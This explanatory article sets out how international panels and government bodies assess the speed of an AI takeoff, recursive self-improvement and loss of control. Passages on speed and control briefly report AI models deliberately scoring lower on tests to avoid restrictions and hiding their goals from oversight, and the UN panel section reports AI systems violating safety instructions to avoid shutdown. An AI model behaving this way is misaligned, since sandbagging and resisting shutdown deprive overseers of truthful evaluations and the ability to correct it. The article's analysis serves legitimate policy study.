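# How governments and international scientific bodies assess the speed of AI takeoff

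## What takeoff speed means and which official bodies assess it

In AI policy, takeoff speed means how quickly AI would go from about human-level ability to far beyond it. Laws and safety tests would have time to catch up during a takeoff lasting decades, but not during one lasting months. Most of the debate is about AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development (R&D), because these systems could help build their successors faster. Between 2023 and 2026, governments, legislatures, intelligence agencies and international expert panels all published judgements on that possibility.

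In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes this condition.

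The modern definition is about pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. A related term, recursive self-improvement, usually means a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. However, the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it only for a loop that needs no human.

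### The feedback loop

The loop starts when AI systems take over research tasks such as writing code and running experiments, which raises monthly research output. Some of that output is better training methods, better data and more efficient code, so the next model is more capable or cheaper to run than the last. The company then uses the new model for research, and the next round starts from a higher level.

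The early steps are already visible. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues also estimate that an automated workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ today. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate per day by the about 500,000 tokens that models used in one benchmark on tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than current ones.

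Hardware could also drive an AI takeoff. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes a software feedback loop from loops that run through chip technology and chip production in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The software loop gets most of the attention because a company can redeploy a better model almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

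### What slows the loop

Researchers have already made some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data, and each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the rate of progress, since some of them duplicate each other's work.

Research also needs compute (processing power) for experiments. The limited data suggest that software progress alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows yet whether they must. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at large scale, though researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success. Training data also limits progress, more so in biology, where feedback comes slowly from the physical world, than in coding, where a computer can check the answer.

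Large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that more efficient algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments cheaper. It is unclear how far companies can reduce the delay.

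Tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit how much it can speed up research. Even if AI made 90% of research work instantaneous, research overall would become at most ten times faster if people did the remaining 10% at their old pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the scenarios that experts brought to a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. In another scenario, the "expanding pie", researchers keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central even while research moves fast.

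The bottleneck can ease, though, if automation keeps reaching new tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one research field raise productivity in others and higher output funds more research. Together, these two effects can offset diminishing returns. This result shows only what is possible in a model, and there is almost no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

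### Why one loop fades and another runs away

In an example with invented figures, a company's AI systems do all its research, and the first doubling of their ability takes 12 months. With twice the ability, they do twice as much research per month. If ideas have become so much harder to find that the next doubling requires 2.5 times as much research, it takes 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 times as long, or 15 months. If it requires only 1.6 times as much, it takes 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8 times as long, or 9.6 months. The table repeats this calculation for ten doublings.

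| Doubling | Ability afterwards | Months needed if each takes 1.25 times as long | Months needed if each takes 0.8 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 4× | 15.0 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 8× | 18.8 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 32× | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 89.4 | 1.6 |
| All ten | | 399 (33 years) | 54 (4.5 years) |

In the slowing loop, ability keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero, and the eleventh doubling alone would take more than nine years. In the accelerating loop, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Taken literally, this calculation implies that ability would become infinite after five years.

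No physical process can grow to infinity in a finite time, partly because each trip round the loop takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each doubling in the example takes at least three months because it needs a new training run. The accelerating loop reaches that minimum at the eighth doubling and then doubles every three months, or sixteenfold a year. This would still be an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard, so an objection to infinite growth does not rule out a very fast explosion.

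Researchers summarize the balance with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. It is how many times ability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. In the invented example, r is about 0.76 for the slowing loop and about 1.47 for the accelerating loop.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but in two of the three the 90% interval extends below the threshold of 1. Using averages of the central estimates, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise more than tenfold in about 17 months, and AI would then advance as far in roughly five weeks as it now does in a year. They list reasons the estimates may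 be too high or too low. For example, the data come from years when compute was also growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. One reason they may be too low is that they omit gains made after a model's initial training.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits r in two, arguing that no number of first-year students adds up to one outstanding researcher. AI must become able to do more kinds of research task and must also do each task with less compute, and an explosion requires both to happen fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, well above 1, and the returns on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of the runs. Neither calculation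 includes a shortage of compute for experiments, so 49% is a poor estimate of the overall probability of an explosion.

### Three questions that official texts blur

Official documents on AI takeoff often answer one of three questions but give the impression that they have answered another. The questions are when AI systems will do most or all AI research, how much faster progress would then be, and whether people would keep control.

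The most plentiful evidence concerns the date of automation. Much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures their time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates that time horizons double every four to seven months. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time at about three months since 2024 and extrapolate to tasks of several months by mid-2028. A longer time horizon brings automation nearer, but it does not directly measure how fast progress would be afterwards. Tadepalli has to assume a particular statistical distribution of task lengths to estimate that speed from time horizons.

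It is quite possible that automating AI research will not accelerate progress. At the Georgetown workshop, some participants described a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but the results are too small to compound, and AI's abilities level off early. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a limit on its general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. Acceleration inside an AI company may also not carry over to other fields, because a system that is excellent at AI research may still need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in a laboratory, before it can do much in medicine or manufacturing.

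Control over AI is also a separate matter from takeoff speed. Toner and colleagues distinguish two dangers of automated research: people oversee less of the work, and they have less time to respond to what it produces. A fast pace makes good oversight harder, but people could also lose oversight at an ordinary pace by delegating too much, since, as Chan and colleagues note, they would lose both the expertise to spot faults and the opportunity to look for them. British prime minister Andy Burnham's message to Parliament's Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026 was that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A government could hold that position whether it expected a takeoff in two years or in fifty.

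### The kinds of official body

An official assessment is a published judgement by a government, legislature or intergovernmental body, or by an expert panel that one of these appointed or mandated. These bodies differ in what information they can access and what they are allowed to say. The table shows the usual pattern, though practice varies by country.

| Kind of body | Who appoints it | May it recommend policy? | Who reviews drafts | What evidence it can see |
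|---|---|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Governments or the United Nations | Usually not | Outside experts, often with government nominees | Mostly published research |
| Foresight team | A ministry or an intergovernmental organisation | It usually sets out options | Officials and invited experts | Published research, interviews, workshops |
| State AI institute | A government department | Varies | Its own staff and officials | AI models, some of them before release |
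| Intelligence agency | The executive | By convention, no | Other analysts and agencies | Secret reporting and open sources |
| Legislative committee or commission | Legislators | Yes | Its members, who agree the text | Witnesses and written submissions |
| Chinese state-affiliated institute | Ministries, party bodies or state academies | Often | Seldom public | Chinese and foreign research, policy documents |

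International panels are broad in membership and scope. According to AISI, the first report in the series now known as the International AI Safety Report brought together 30 countries to survey the scientific evidence. However, a panel that relies on published research learns about work inside companies only when someone publishes it.

State institutes come closer to assessing takeoff speed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented AISI, under its original name, as the first state-backed organisation of its kind, with a mission to minimise surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It also quotes Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously. AISI says it has access to leading models before release and privileged access to developers' methods. By the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested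 more than 30 models in two years but had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so the published record only partly shows what the institute knew.

Evidence and advice are also less separate than the formal rules suggest. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the Trends Report does not aim to make policy recommendations, but in the accompanying factsheet the government promises to use the report to inform policy decisions. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and in November 2026 its directors published a letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

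Legislative committees can recommend whatever their members agree on, but they depend on what witnesses choose to tell them. Company employees who testify know the research best and also have an interest in how legislators see it. Intelligence agencies can collect information that companies and foreign states prefer to hide, but outsiders cannot check the sources behind the agencies' published conclusions.

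All of them lack much of the evidence they need to assess speed itself. A better estimate of r requires figures on how companies divide their research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Companies hold those figures, and Chan and colleagues found that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

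## The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Experts have since published an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates. The latest full report, from February 2026, concludes that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

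### How experts write the report

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chairs the project. More than 30 people write the text, and outside specialists review early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to an advisory panel of government nominees, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that over 100 experts were involved in the latest edition.

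Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). China is among the 29, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not. Bengio said the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

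The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that the panel of nominees gives only technical feedback and that the writers have full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, but the report includes a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, or even of Bengio.

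Bengio's other work explains the disclaimer. He co-authored Chan and colleagues' paper on a possible intelligence explosion, but as chair he oversees a report whose contributors hold very different views. The writing group for 2026 includes Tom Davidson, who models how automated research could produce explosive growth. The senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually. Such a group will seldom agree on a single forecast of takeoff speed.

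Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft of the 2026 report, so their staff had a chance to correct mistakes about their own field. The report is still based on published evidence.

### From scaling to AI research automation

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* appeared in May 2024. In its foreword, Bengio noted that experts agreed in some areas but disagreed about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, especially those of future systems.

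The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. It said that advances in the coming months and years could range from "slow to extremely rapid". According to the report, experts disagreed mainly about whether scaling, the practice of training models with ever more compute and data, would overcome remaining limits such as unreliability on long computer tasks. Scaling had often overcome the limits of earlier models. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much compute as the largest models of 2023, rising to 10,000 times as much by 2030.

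On this view, fast progress would come mostly from larger inputs. Bengio raised another possibility in a note he added just before publication. After the report was finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3. It did very well on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio, like many experts, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that researchers needed to understand better how AI developers' growing use of AI affects the speed of AI development. He did not estimate the effect.

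Later that year the team decided that one report a year was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In October, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the 50% time horizon of leading systems on software and reasoning tasks had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The best models also solved over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40% in late 2024.

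The October update contains very little about AI research automation. It notes that better mathematical reasoning helps AI contribute to AI research, and that researchers already use AI to optimise algorithms, but it describes AI systems as useful research assistants and "not yet autonomous scientists". One evaluation of an automated research system had found shallow literature reviews and a high rate of failed experiments. The update gives no forecast of the pace of progress, but it repeats the UK National Cyber Security Centre's estimate of a 95% or greater chance that AI will make cyberattacks more effective by 2027.

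Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *Second Key Update* (2025) was published on 25 November and covers technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, describes this update as the second of two. The February 2026 report still appears to be the latest edition.

That report moves AI research automation into the executive summary, as its example of what could make progress accelerate dramatically. The topic was a late addition by Bengio in January 2025, and within 13 months it had become part of the main argument.

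### Three plausible paths

Section 1.3 of the International AI Safety Report 2026 covers AI capabilities by 2030. The report considers a slowdown or plateau, continued progress at current rates, and dramatic acceleration all plausible, and it reprints four OECD scenarios to illustrate the range. It gives no probabilities for these paths, but the lack of consensus does not make them equally likely. Elsewhere, the report notes that most experts expect AI to keep improving, which counts against a complete plateau but is compatible with a slowdown.

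The case for continued progress is that the inputs are still growing. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. The International AI Safety Report estimates that companies could keep increasing compute at this rate until about 2030 without reaching hard limits on chips or energy. It projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and that planned construction in the United States can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts.

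Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. The summary of section 1.3 says training compute will grow 125-fold by 2030, but the main text says roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth produces the smaller number in three years and the larger one in five. The report also states that efficiency gains at the top of the estimated range would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030, but four years of sixfold annual gains would reduce it by a factor of about 1,300. Policymakers who regulate models by training compute would need to know which figures are right.

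Rising costs could slow AI progress. A leading training run already costs about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If AI products do not earn enough, investors may cut back, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. High-quality text is also finite, and developers already train models on nearly as much as is available on the public internet. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this works less well in fields such as strategic planning.

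The International AI Safety Report argues that a feedback loop could accelerate AI progress. If each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier, the report says, decades of progress could happen in years. That condition is not enough to produce acceleration, because it also holds in the slowing loop described in the previous section. The report does not estimate whether the returns to research effort are high enough for an explosion.

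After the report came out, researchers were still divided over the timelines of recursive improvement and over whether it is possible at all, according to the March 2026 interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

### The forecasting pilot

The only probabilities of acceleration in section 1.3 come from a pilot study that METR (2025) conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute and published on 20 August 2025. The participants were eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments or on a forecasting platform. One of the specialists had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had research experience in machine learning. METR acknowledges that the specialists do not represent AI experts in general.

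The participants estimated the chance that AI would advance at least as far in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, if a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

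This makes the threshold very demanding. If training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold between 2018 and 2024, in line with estimates in the 2026 report, then effective compute grew 15-fold a year, or about 11 million-fold over the six years. Both groups of forecasters doubted that growth in physical compute would speed up much. If it stayed at fivefold a year, algorithms would have to become 675 times more efficient each year to fit the same six years of progress into two. A threefold gain in efficiency, which used to take a year, would have to take about two months, so AI could double the pace of progress and still fall far short of the threshold.

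The 20% figure is the chance of a very large acceleration by 2029, and the chance of a smaller or later one must be higher. Bengio and colleagues describe the question as one about "the next few years" and mention neither the 2029 deadline nor effective compute, so a reader could easily take 20% as the chance that automated research will ever cause a large acceleration.

The participants also answered a conditional version of the question, which assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the specialists' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The 2026 report describes the estimates of "forecasters" as increasing to 18%, which is the superforecasters' median alone. Because it omits the specialists' figure, a reader could conclude that the specialists lowered their estimate when they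 assumed more capable AI.

A different assumption, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, had a much larger effect. Under that assumption, the specialists thought the acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained far more sceptical. This result is more relevant to full automation than the one about month-long projects, but Bengio and colleagues do not mention it when they describe the pilot.

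METR calls these results only suggestive. With eight answers, one person can shift the median by changing their mind. METR also found signs that participants had understood the terms differently, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The results still show that a small group of well-informed people considered a very steep acceleration within about three years unlikely but possible, which is roughly how the 2026 report uses them.

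The two groups disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to society. They estimated the probability of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained. A government that knew a fast takeoff was coming would therefore still get conflicting advice about its effects.

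### Research tasks and software tasks

The International AI Safety Report calls the evidence on AI-assisted research mixed. On a benchmark of AI research engineering, AI agents did better than people on two-hour tasks but worse on eight-hour tasks. The report warns that real research is harder to automate than these results suggest, because researchers face unclear goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm works better.

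The benchmark appears to be METR's RE-Bench. Forecasters in the pilot did not consider high scores on it very informative, since many of them already expected AI to beat the best people on it by 2027. One participant thought the benchmark poorly captured novelty and open-ended planning, which matter a great deal for speeding up research. AI's results on RE-Bench are therefore weak evidence for or against a fast takeoff.

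Studies of ordinary programming also conflict. Some found that developers completed certain tasks 20% to 30% faster with AI. In another study, experienced programmers believed that AI was helping them, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. Developers, including those at AI companies, may therefore misjudge how much AI speeds up their work.

The International AI Safety Report bases its projections on time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for software tasks was 30 minutes (section 1.2 gives 25 minutes), and it had doubled about every seven months for six years. The October update gave a longer horizon of two hours because it used a lower success rate. If the trend continues, AI systems will complete tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and tasks of several days by 2030.

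The projection depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. The increase in the October update, from 18 minutes to two hours in one year, corresponds to a doubling about every 4.4 months. The seven-month figure is an average over six years, so it does not reflect this recent acceleration. The table applies both rates from a starting point of 30 minutes in December 2025 and assumes that the horizon at 80% success grows as fast as the one at 50%. It counts a working day as eight hours.

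| Date | Task length if it doubles every 7 months | Task length if it doubles every 4.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 5.4 hours | 22 hours (about 3 working days) |
| January 2030 | 64 hours (8 working days) | 1,125 hours (about 28 working weeks) |
| December 2030 | 190 hours (24 working days) | 6,400 hours (over 3 working years) |

"By 2030" is also ambiguous. At the slower rate, the projection triples between the beginning and the end of that year.

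The International AI Safety Report gives several reasons for caution. An 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer. The test tasks also leave out much of what makes real software work difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. These are good reasons to doubt that a system with a time horizon of one week could replace an engineer for a week, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend itself, because the tests had the same limitations throughout the six years.

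### What a review of published research can establish

No one has observed a complete feedback loop in which AI does all the research that improves AI. A literature review therefore cannot estimate how often such loops lead to runaway progress, the way a medical review can estimate how often a treatment works, and has to combine indirect evidence instead. Most of the evidence Bengio and colleagues use, including the growth of compute and the time horizons, helps to estimate when AI might automate research. Apart from the pilot, they have hardly any evidence about how much faster progress would then become.

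The evidence gaps listed in the International AI Safety Report include a "minimal empirical understanding" of feedback loops from AI that automates its own development. According to the report, it is unclear how much human oversight automated research would need, or whether slow, large-scale experiments would hold it back. The report adds that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will acquire specific capabilities, and that the supply of training data, energy, chips and capital beyond 2030 is uncertain.

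The International AI Safety Report gives governments good reason to think that shortages of chips or energy will not stop AI progress before 2030. It also shows that experts who have studied the possibility of dramatic acceleration take it seriously. Governments in 29 countries can cite these conclusions without relying on an AI company or an advocacy group.

The International AI Safety Report's main finding about pace is that progress by 2030 could range from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. This is of limited use as a forecast because almost any outcome would be consistent with it. The finding could also stay the same until shortly before a takeoff, since experts may keep disagreeing until the evidence is overwhelming. The projections of task length are more informative because events could prove them wrong.

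Because of this uncertainty, Bengio and colleagues call it essential for policymakers to plan for several scenarios, which comes close to a recommendation. They also suggest that it will be important to monitor indicators such as performance on real-world tasks and the rate of algorithmic innovation. Their examples do not include the share of AI companies' research done by AI, which would be one of the most direct signs that a feedback loop had begun.

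### Speed and loss of control

The International AI Safety Report (section 2.2.2) defines loss of control as scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a scenario would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use this ability, and have been deployed where they can do harm. According to the report, current systems lack the necessary capabilities. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, partly because they disagree about future capabilities.

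Takeoff speed affects each of these conditions. A faster takeoff would bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to find and correct harmful tendencies in AI systems. The International AI Safety Report notes that automating AI research could accelerate loss of control scenarios. Competition could lead companies to spend less on safeguards and deploy AI in sensitive settings, among which the report includes AI research. An AI system that does research at an AI company may have access to the compute and code used to build its successor.

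The International AI Safety Report does not develop this into an argument about takeoff. It refers readers to section 1.3 for AI research automation, but that section covers little about control beyond the uncertainty over human oversight. The report also focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and leaves most discussion of the passive form, in which people delegate too much, to another section. It does not say whether a one-year takeoff is more dangerous than a ten-year one.

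Loss of control also makes speed harder to measure. AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. If models did this in real evaluations, official bodies could underestimate how fast capabilities were growing. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, Bengio said a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The interview mentions early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and it remains unclear how such behaviour will carry over to ordinary use.

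### The cost of delay

The 2026 report came out on 3 February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025. Two months is a short gap for a review of about 220 pages, but many of the studies were already older. The forecasters in the pilot, for example, made their estimates around the time OpenAI released GPT-5, in August 2025. By December 2026, even the newest evidence in the report was a year old. In a year, task lengths grow 3.3-fold if they double every seven months and 6.6-fold if they double every 4.4 months.

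Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave society unprotected. A takeoff would make waiting riskier. If AI progress reached the pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, a year of today's progress every five weeks, AI would advance by more than a year and a half at today's rate in the two months between the report's cut-off and its publication.

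More frequent updates would help, but only if companies or evaluators publish the relevant evidence. Some has appeared since the cut-off. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily news digest, quotes a November 2026 report in The Verge about METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, probably because it used AI extensively in research. METR did not measure effective compute, so the result cannot be compared directly with the threefold acceleration in the pilot. But Bengio asked in January 2025 for evidence about how AI affects the speed of its own development, and this result is an example.

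## United Nations assessments

In July 2026, a United Nations panel co-chaired by Bengio published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, which finds that AI progress has not slowed and may be accelerating. The report also describes a feedback loop from automating AI research and lists self-improving systems among possible long-term developments, but it gives no dates or probabilities for either.

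### How the panel came about

The General Assembly established the panel by resolution in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, including China and Russia, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still has two members from the United States, as many as from China. All 40 serve in a personal capacity. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

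The members met in Madrid in April, split into seven working groups and, according to Ressa, wrote the report in about six weeks. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review of drafts (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). An AI panel that slow would be no help with a takeoff, but six weeks gives outsiders little chance to catch mistakes. Bengio said at a June briefing to the General Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary*, 2026). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

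### What the panel says about speed

The executive summary cites a study in which AI systems' time horizons on certain software tasks doubled every four to seven months. The panel writes that if this continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that now take human programmers days or weeks. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports the forecast without that condition.

The chapter on AI science and trajectories has the panel's best evidence of acceleration. METR's time horizons doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and have doubled every 4.6 months since. An index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks, rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The two measures cover largely the same models, so they are not independent evidence of acceleration. Neither shows that the automation of AI research caused the change. The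 same chapter describes another possible cause, the shift to "reasoning models", which use more computing power while answering a question.

The panel also reports large jumps in test scores. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Scores like these are poor evidence about acceleration, because they must level off near 100% however fast AI improves. The panel warns that models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests.

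The chapter's summary makes stronger claims about the future than its main text does. The summary says the field is advancing towards agent networks and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". The main text lists self-improving agents among "possible" trajectories, along with "exponential acceleration of the technology", and says shortages of energy and high-quality data hamper steady progress. The panel does not define the long term in years. "Exponential acceleration" is also ambiguous, because METR's time horizons already grow exponentially, whereas in a takeoff the doubling time would keep shrinking.

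### AI research automation and loss of control

The panel discusses AI research automation in a section on AI agents. It cites the mixed RE-Bench results from the International AI Safety Report, but calls such results "a floor, not a ceiling" because models have improved since.

The panel adds that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. It says this creates a feedback loop that "some forecasters expect will accelerate capability advances", but not how many forecasters expect this or how large an acceleration they expect. The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the size of the acceleration. If writing code takes 40% of a research team's time and AI does three quarters of that work instantly, the team saves 30% of its hours and can do about 1.4 times as much research, or less if people have to check the code. The panel does not discuss whether returns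 to research effort are high enough for progress to keep accelerating.

The panel says the feedback loop makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control. It also says the risk grows significantly as people grant AI systems more agency, and that oversight methods do not adequately cover systems that hide their goals or recognise tests. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The panel gives no probability of loss of control and does not compare a fast takeoff with a slow one.

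Bengio went further at the launch on 1 July, according to a United Nations transcript. He described recursive self-improvement step by step and called it one plausible scenario. He said some people at AI companies thought it might be as close as 18 months to two years away, but that he was agnostic. Ressa told the same press conference that progress was accelerating, omitting the report's qualifier "potentially".

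### Missing disagreement

Although the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, it documents almost no disagreement about speed. According to a disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus and members need not endorse every point, but no member records a dissent. The panel's list of evidence gaps includes productivity, jobs and environmental effects, but not the speed of AI progress or self-improvement.

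Bengio told reporters that the report stresses uncertainty about future progress. He said some researchers believe AI has reached a plateau, a view for which he saw no evidence, while others expect the trend to continue. But the chapter on trajectories describes only one path, from today's agents to self-improving ones. The economics chapter presents much more disagreement, with forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation.

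In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel played down its internal disagreements. They want it to set out competing views and use fixed terms for its level of confidence. They also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies on evidence, including the doubling times, from developers and groups close to them. This objection applies better to the 75% figure for code, which only the companies can count, than to the doubling times, which come from METR, a nonprofit.

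Ressa explains the cautious text differently. She said that 40 scientists who must agree build towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But a compromise between the most and least worried members may not be a floor, because it could overstate the concern of some of them. The disclaimer allows for this.

### When evidence comes too late

The panel adopts the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report and warns that by the time evidence exists, it may be too late to act. At the launch, Bengio gave the example of studies of AI's effect on jobs, which take one or two years while AI keeps improving. At the doubling times the panel cites, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow at least 11-fold during a two-year study.

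Acting before the evidence is clear makes sense when a government could not act fast enough afterwards. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and enforce, but the signs of a takeoff become unmistakable only one year before serious harm. A government that waits for those signs will be a year late. If a regulator already had the power to impose the same rule within three months, the government could wait for the signs and still act in time. Creating such powers in advance is a form of early action that imposes relatively little burden if no takeoff comes.

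The harm a measure would itself do also matters. In an invented example, a fast takeoff has a 10% chance of happening, clear evidence has a 50% chance of coming too late, and a measure adopted in time would prevent 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units. A reporting rule that does one unit of harm is therefore worth adopting now, but a halt to AI development that does 20 units is worth it only if a fast takeoff is much more likely. The evidence dilemma is a good argument for reversible measures that do little harm, but it cannot justify drastic ones without an estimate of the odds, which the panel does not provide.

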